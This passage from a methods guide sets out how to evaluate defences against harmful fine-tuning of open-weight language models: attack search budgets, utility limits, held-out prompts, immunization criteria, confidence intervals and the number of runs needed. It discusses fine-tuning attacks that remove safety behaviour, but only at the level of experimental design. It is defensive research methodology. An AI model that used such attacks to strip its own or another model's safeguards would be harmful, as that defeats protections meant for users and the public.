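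No search can cover every setting, so it helps to know which ones matter. In a check on Llama 3.1, Hossain and colleagues found that letting the search choose between more optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) did not make a LoRA attack stronger. Giving the attacker 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. For that model at least, the amount of data the threat statement allows the attacker mattered more than the optimiser.

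Picking the strongest of many attack attempts also inflates the result. If testing errors shift each attempt's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 40 equally strong attempts will look about 0.065 more harmful than it is, on average. The researcher should therefore keep the winning model and score it again on new requests. This corrects for a lucky test score but still counts the effect of a lucky training run, which benefits an attacker because it produces a more harmful model.

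A search over ordinary settings is still a weaker test than an attack designed for a particular defence. The best person to design that attack is probably someone who wants the defence to fail. Qi and colleagues say that any claim of resistance to deliberate attackers requires testing against such a tailored attack. They compare the field with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Leading conferences published defences against these for a decade, and researchers kept breaking them with small adaptations of known attacks.

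The selected attack must also leave the model working. TamperBench allows the MMLU-Pro score to fall by at most 10%, which is a reasonable but arbitrary limit. Raising the limit to 20% made the attacks more harmful, especially on two of the Qwen3 models, so a researcher should fix the main limit in advance and also report results for a second one.

A relative limit has two weaknesses. First, it permits a low score after the attack if the defence has already damaged the model. With a 10% limit, a control that starts at 45% must keep 40.5%, while a defended model that starts at 18% needs to keep only 16.2%, which may be of little use to an attacker. The comparison should therefore report absolute scores beside the limit. Second, the limit can be smaller than the margin of error. For a model that gets 40% right on a 500-question exam, the permitted fall is four points, which is less than twice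 the 2.2-point standard error of a single score.

### Several strengths and fresh requests

The ranking of defences can change with the strength of the attack, so testing at one strength isn't enough. A sensible minimum is to test harmless fine-tuning, a weak attack and the strongest attack in the threat statement. The number of training steps alone doesn't determine an attack's strength. Huang and colleagues found that a model's harmfulness score rose substantially with more steps on harmful data, but hardly changed with more steps on film-review sentences.

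Testing during the attack shows how long the defence held. The tests should be closest together at the start, for instance after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, because much of the damage can come early. Che and colleagues saw some unlearning methods fail after a single step. If the first test comes after 100 steps, the researcher can't tell whether a defence failed at step 5 or step 95. The researcher also needs to run separate short attacks and tune the settings for each length, because an attacker with only 30 steps would choose the settings that do the most damage in 30 steps.

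Huang and colleagues say that defence training, the attack and the safety test should each use a different set of harmful requests. They add that a defence is meaningless if its developer already knows the attacker's data. A reworded request tests almost the same thing as the original, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. A stricter method is to leave one type of harm, such as fraud, out of the defence training and use it in the attack and the test.

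### Checking the design against four criteria

Domenic Rosati and co-authors, the developers of RepNoise, proposed four criteria for calling a model "immunized" against harmful fine-tuning. They are a useful check on whether a study has measured everything it needs:

| Criterion | Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | The model never becomes harmful under attack (strong form), or does so only after a stated number of steps (weak form) | Harmfulness at each attack strength and during training |
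| Stability | The model still does harmless tasks well | Utility before the attack, next to the control's |
| Generalisation | Resistance extends to harmful data that the defence training did not include | Results with new examples and new types of harm |
| Trainability (optional) | Users can still teach the model harmless tasks | Improvement on a task that the model does badly at first |

Trainability is optional because requiring it might rule out some promising methods. But Rosati and his co-authors also argue that people would press developers to release undefended models if nobody could fine-tune the defended ones. Measuring trainability also helps researchers avoid mistaking a failure to learn for safety. In one of Antidote's tests, LDIFS looked safe partly because its model had learned very little.

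They suggest two thresholds for resistance, both based on the undefended control. Under the strict one, the attacked model must be no more harmful than the control was before any attack (D1 ≤ U0). Under the lenient one, D1 only has to be below U1, which means the post-attack gain is positive. They don't think passing only the lenient threshold is enough to count as an actual defence. In the invented example, defences A, B and C all pass the lenient threshold, but none comes close to passing the strict one.

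None of the four criteria requires a defence to improve safety before the attack. The proposal recommends only that a defended model be no less safe at release than the control, so a defence could satisfy all four with D0 equal to U0. A study that follows the criteria could therefore test a defence well but lack the baseline gain needed to study whether safety before an attack predicts safety after it.

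The criteria also cover only fine-tuning, but Kuo and colleagues show that safeguards tested only against fine-tuning can fail when the model is changed in other ways.

### How many prompts

In the experiment by Akram and colleagues, Booster kept five refusals out of ten after the attack. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how little that establishes. For an observed share p out of n prompts, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

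[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model refuses five of ten prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate is about 24% to 76%. If it refuses 150 of 300, the interval narrows to about 44% to 56%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts.

A perfect score also needs a confidence interval. A model that gives harmful answers to 3% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving none in a test of 100, so a perfect score on 100 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. This matters most before the attack, when many models have failure rates near zero. If one defended model gives usable answers to 1% of harmful requests and another to 2%, a researcher would need about 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference,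 or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Using harder requests, on which even the control fails fairly often, is usually better than adding more prompts.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the prompts as a random sample from all those the tester could have written. The standard error of an average score is then the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. This formula works for fractional scores such as StrongREJECT's, which the Wilson formula doesn't cover. It works badly when the average is near zero, because a model with no failures would get a standard error of zero.

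The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a test translates each of 60 requests into five languages, a model will often respond in the same way to all five versions of a request. If language makes no difference, the 300 prompts give no more information than the original 60. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

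Asking each question several times reduces the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. Further answers could bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, because the remaining third of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

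Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time may refuse it every time at temperature zero. The answers then stop varying, but the score depends more heavily on which requests the tester included. The score also describes a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

### An interval for the difference in gains

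Separate intervals for the four scores are a wasteful way to judge whether a gain shrank. All the models answer the same prompts, and some prompts are harder to refuse than others. Miller recommends subtracting the models' scores prompt by prompt, which removes much of this shared variation. The same method extends to two gains. For prompt i, the difference is

dᵢ = (U1ᵢ − D1ᵢ) − (U0ᵢ − D0ᵢ)

and the 95% interval is the average of the dᵢ, plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √n.

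Take the invented example in which the control rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the defended model from 0.05 to 0.75. Suppose that there are 300 prompts, that each reply either is usable or isn't, and that no reply becomes safer after the attack. The attack could have had these effects:

| Which model began to give a usable answer | Prompts | dᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 0 |
| Only the control | 30 | +1 |
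| Only the defended model | 90 | −1 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 |

The average dᵢ is (30 − 90) / 300 = −0.20, so the post-attack gain is 0.20 smaller than the baseline gain. The standard deviation is 0.60, which gives an interval from −0.27 to −0.13. Treating the four scores as if they came from four unrelated sets of prompts would give a wider interval, from −0.29 to −0.11. Four separate sets would each need about 500 prompts to give an interval as narrow as the paired one.

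### How many training runs

The paired interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the researcher trained each attacked model once, the interval applies only to those two models, and another run of the same attack might produce models that behave differently. In retests of RepNoise, the worst of five runs was often far more harmful than the published one.

Suppose that the standard deviation between runs is 0.04, about the largest that Fraser and colleagues' results imply. With R runs of the attack on each model, the variance of the difference in gains is roughly

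0.60² / n + 2 × 0.04² / R

The factor of 2 is there because both the control and the defended model go through the attack. The released models have fixed weights, so their scores add no variation between runs. In the example, this gives:

| Prompts | Attack runs per model | 95% interval for the difference in gains |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | −0.33 to −0.07 |
| 3,000 | 1 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| 300 | 5 | −0.28 to −0.12 |

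Adding four runs per model narrows the interval considerably more than using ten times as many prompts. A researcher with only one run couldn't calculate the interval, because a single run can't show how much runs differ. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, so a real interval would be somewhat wider than the one in the last row.

If the claim is about a method instead of a particular model, the researcher would have to build the defended model several times and attack each version, because training the defence is also partly random. Few developers are likely to do this with a method that needs as much compute as TAR, but they can still limit their claim to the weights they released.

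### A direct test of prediction

A single careful comparison shows whether one defence kept its advantage. To learn whether baseline gain predicts post-attack gain, a researcher needs many defences on the same starting model, all facing the same attack budget. The two sets of gains can then go into a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. If kᵢ is the difference between a defence's two ranks and N is the number of defences, then, without ties,

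ρ = 1 − 6 Σkᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

With ten defences, ρ has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. At that value, the 95% interval would run from just above zero to about 0.9, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to very strong. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.5, ten defences would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. It would take around 30 defences to raise that to 80%.

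Thirty different methods may not exist. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences that developers apply before release, and with 15 methods the threshold is about 0.52. A researcher can add versions of the same defence with different settings, but ten versions of Booster aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, so the interval should come from resampling whole families of defences rather than single models.

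The selection of defences matters as much as the number. To avoid floor and ceiling effects, the researcher should include some defences that do poorly before the attack, use a control that has room for improvement, and choose a main attack that isn't too strong. The researcher should also name the main attack strength in advance. Otherwise, they could calculate a correlation at each of five strengths and report whichever was most striking.

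The choice of prompts can, by chance, create a small correlation between baseline and post-attack gains. If a test happens to include many requests that one defence handles well, that defence will look good at both stages. To avoid this, the researcher can split the prompts at random and calculate baseline gains from one half and post-attack gains from the other. Comparing the two halves at the same stage also shows how reliable the scores are.

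The last step is to check the result on defences that weren't used to produce it, preferably from other developers. Before attacking them, the researcher publishes a forecast of how they will rank in safety afterwards, based on baseline gain alone. A simple measure of success is the share of pairs that the forecast puts in the right order. Guessing would get half of them right. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 73%. A developer choosing between two defences might reasonably decide that an error rate of more than one in four is too high to skip the attack.

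If the study also forecasts the size of post-attack gains, it should compare its error with the error from predicting that every new defence will have the average post-attack gain of the earlier ones. Baseline gain is useful for forecasting size only if using it gives a smaller error.

### What to pay for

Testing ten defences and a control at three attack strengths, with 40 tries and five repeat runs for each combination, takes 11 × 3 × 45 = 1,485 training runs. Testing 30 defences and a control takes 4,185. TamperBench's sweeps used 6,720, so a well-funded group could do this with models of similar size, although building the defended models would cost extra.

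Evaluators can simplify some of the grading with little loss of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that a simple program for reading exam answers agreed with a language-model grader 98.4% of the time. TAR was an exception, so any model with an unusually low score is worth checking with the language-model grader. Evaluators can also use a simpler judge to pick out the strongest attacks, then score those attacks with a better one.

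If the budget is tight, it is better to reduce the search from 40 tries to 20 for every model, and to report the reduction. Dropping the pre-attack scores would save almost nothing, since they require no training. Dropping the control would save only one model's share of the runs, and neither gain can be calculated without it. Cutting repeat runs would also save little, because they are only a ninth of the total when the search uses 40 tries.

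How much testing a study needs also depends on its purpose. A developer checking whether a defence meets a security claim can stop at the first confirmed attack that breaks it within the stated budget. A study of prediction has to keep testing after a defence fails, because it needs a comparable score for every defence, including those that fail at once.

A researcher with little money can still run a useful comparison. Testing one defence and one control at a single strength, with ten tries and five repeat runs for each, takes 30 training runs. That is enough for the four scores and a rough interval, but not for any claim about other attacks. Releasing the defended weights, the code and the results of every try would let others extend the work and help settle disputes. Huang and colleagues describe the retests of RepNoise and TAR as having become "very controversial", and outsiders can judge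 that dispute only because the developers had released both models.

The results of one comparison fit in a short table. This one continues the invented example, with further invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Anyone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, knowing how the defence works |
| Attack budget | 1,000 harmful examples, 500 steps, 40 tries per model |
| Control | Same starting model, with ordinary training on the same safety examples |
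| Test | 300 requests absent from defence training and attack; same format and judge throughout |
| Harmfulness before | Control 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35); defended 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) |
| Harmfulness after, average of five runs | Control 0.80; defended 0.75 |
| Harmfulness after, worst run | Control 0.84; defended 0.80 |
| Exam score, before and after | Control 45% and 43%; defended 42% and 40% |
| Improvement on a new harmless task | Control 20 points; defended 18 points |
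| Baseline gain | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| Post-attack gain | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) |
| Difference in gains | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
| Not tested | Weaker attacks, other types of harm, changes other than fine-tuning |
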